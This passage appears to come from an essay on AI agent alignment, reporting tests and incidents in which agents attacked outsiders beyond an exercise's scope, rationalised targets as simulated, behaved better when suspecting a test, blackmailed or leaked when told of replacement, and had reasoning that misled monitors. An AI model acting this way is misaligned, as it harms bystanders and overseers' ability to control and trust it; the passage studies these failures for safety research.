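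The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers to this question, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the real year. In 17 per cent it used the wrongness of attacking a bystander as a reason to go ahead, arguing that no genuine exercise would authorise an attack on an outsider, so this outsider must be part of the exercise.

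The researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. They therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They ruled out poor reasoning ability as an alternative explanation because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did. The explanation remains uncertain, partly because AISI doesn't know how Anthropic trained the model.

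A correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the model considered the same point while it worked. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the model may never have considered it. The OpenAI incident is clearer evidence here, because those agents wrote while working that the attack was unauthorised, and METR found none that mistook it for part of the exercise.

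Both incidents therefore suggest that the agents knew what humans value. Järviniemi and colleagues think alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. Soares describes a similar problem at an imagined company, whose AI kept its skills in new situations but lost its willingness to be switched off.

### How often agents go too far

The earlier benchmarks of office work and abstention measured milder failures, such as changing a calendar without permission or cancelling a flight too soon. AISI built a test for a more serious failure, measuring how far an agent goes towards attacking somebody outside a cybersecurity exercise. An AI wrote the 100 scenarios, each with an exercise, a clearly described target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. Everything in the test is simulated.

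| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 per cent | out of scope or harmful |
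| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | practical obstacles |

The reasons behind these rates matter as much as the rates themselves. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model that decided on the same basis might carry it out. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on its reasoning length in 153 of 200 runs and might have gone further in a longer test. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

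Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, and AISI says it cannot separate this effect from a real improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause of the better results.

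These scenarios deliberately put agents under pressure, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a much larger and more varied set of records. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training. It found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. In all four, Claude had a better excuse than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test, because the people running the exercise had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error.

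The scan is good evidence that such conduct is rare, but most of those agents had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million such tests would produce about 21 incidents. The scans did not cover customers' use of Claude, which normally runs with the safeguards on.

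Opportunity mattered in the OpenAI incident too. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the attack, but most also never found the messages. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined the attack.

### Training agents to respect limits

If training produced the gap between knowing and acting, different training might close it. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, a document describing how it should behave. The model then wrote 7,137 pairs of dilemmas, each pair differing in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether the agent has proper authorisation. It also wrote criteria for judging each answer, graded its own answers against the criteria and the document, and trained on the best ones.

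All the lessons were single exchanges of text, but the model also behaved better as an agent. In one test, an email agent learns that its company plans to replace it, and can respond by blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting a person die. The rate of these actions fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent. On a separate test of harmful requests, the model's harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while its score on similar harmless tasks stayed at about 77. So the model did not become safer by refusing everything, which would have brought back the paralysis objection.

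The detailed criteria were essential. In a reinforcement learning version, the researchers graded answers only against the general document, and the harm score rose to 26.7. This suggests that a model may need to practise applying a principle to particular cases before it can follow that principle reliably.

The results suggest that lessons learned in conversation can carry over to action. But Zhang and colleagues did not train specifically for staying within a task, and neither test resembles a long exercise in which every permitted route has already failed. The method also relies on the model to grade itself, and a model that accepts bad excuses for its own conduct might also accept them when grading.

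If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, they may unintentionally reward reasoning that makes a forbidden shortcut look permissible. Järviniemi and colleagues propose this as an explanation for Mythos 5's behavior, though their evidence is indirect. Ward and colleagues' method of confining cheating to removable parts of a network might help, but they tested it on much smaller models and simpler cheats.

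### Letting the model fill in the gaps

Language models now answer many questions like the one about side effects in Yudkowsky's cancer example. One could argue that people no longer need tasks with a small value footprint, because they can give an AI a large, loosely worded task and trust it to supply the limits they forgot to mention. Christiano's AI that predicts human judgements would work much like this.

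The July incidents support half of this argument. Most of the models that AISI questioned could say that attacking the maintainer would harm a real person and was out of scope, although nobody had written a rule about software maintainers. This makes the second premise of the small-task reply easier to accept, because a model will recognise many obvious limits that people leave unstated. But recognising a limit meets neither condition in AISI's definition of an aligned model, which is one that reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it (AISI 2026).

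Designers might be able to use what models know about values to restrict what an agent can do, by having a second model check each action before the agent takes it. This check would probably have stopped some of the attacks, since several models answered correctly when someone asked the right question.

An agent's reasoning can also persuade a checker to accept its actions. Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, so a checker should not rely on the agent's own account of its situation. Even a separate model may not be independent enough. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the OpenAI transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, after an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, a reviewing model suggested that this was less worrying than it seemed, partly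 because the other agents had approved it. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier attack by Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

A small footprint is therefore still useful even if models understand values well, because it leaves the checker fewer judgements to get right. Suppose a checker is correct 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of answering every question of value correctly is 95 per cent if a task raises five such questions, but 13 per cent if it raises 200.
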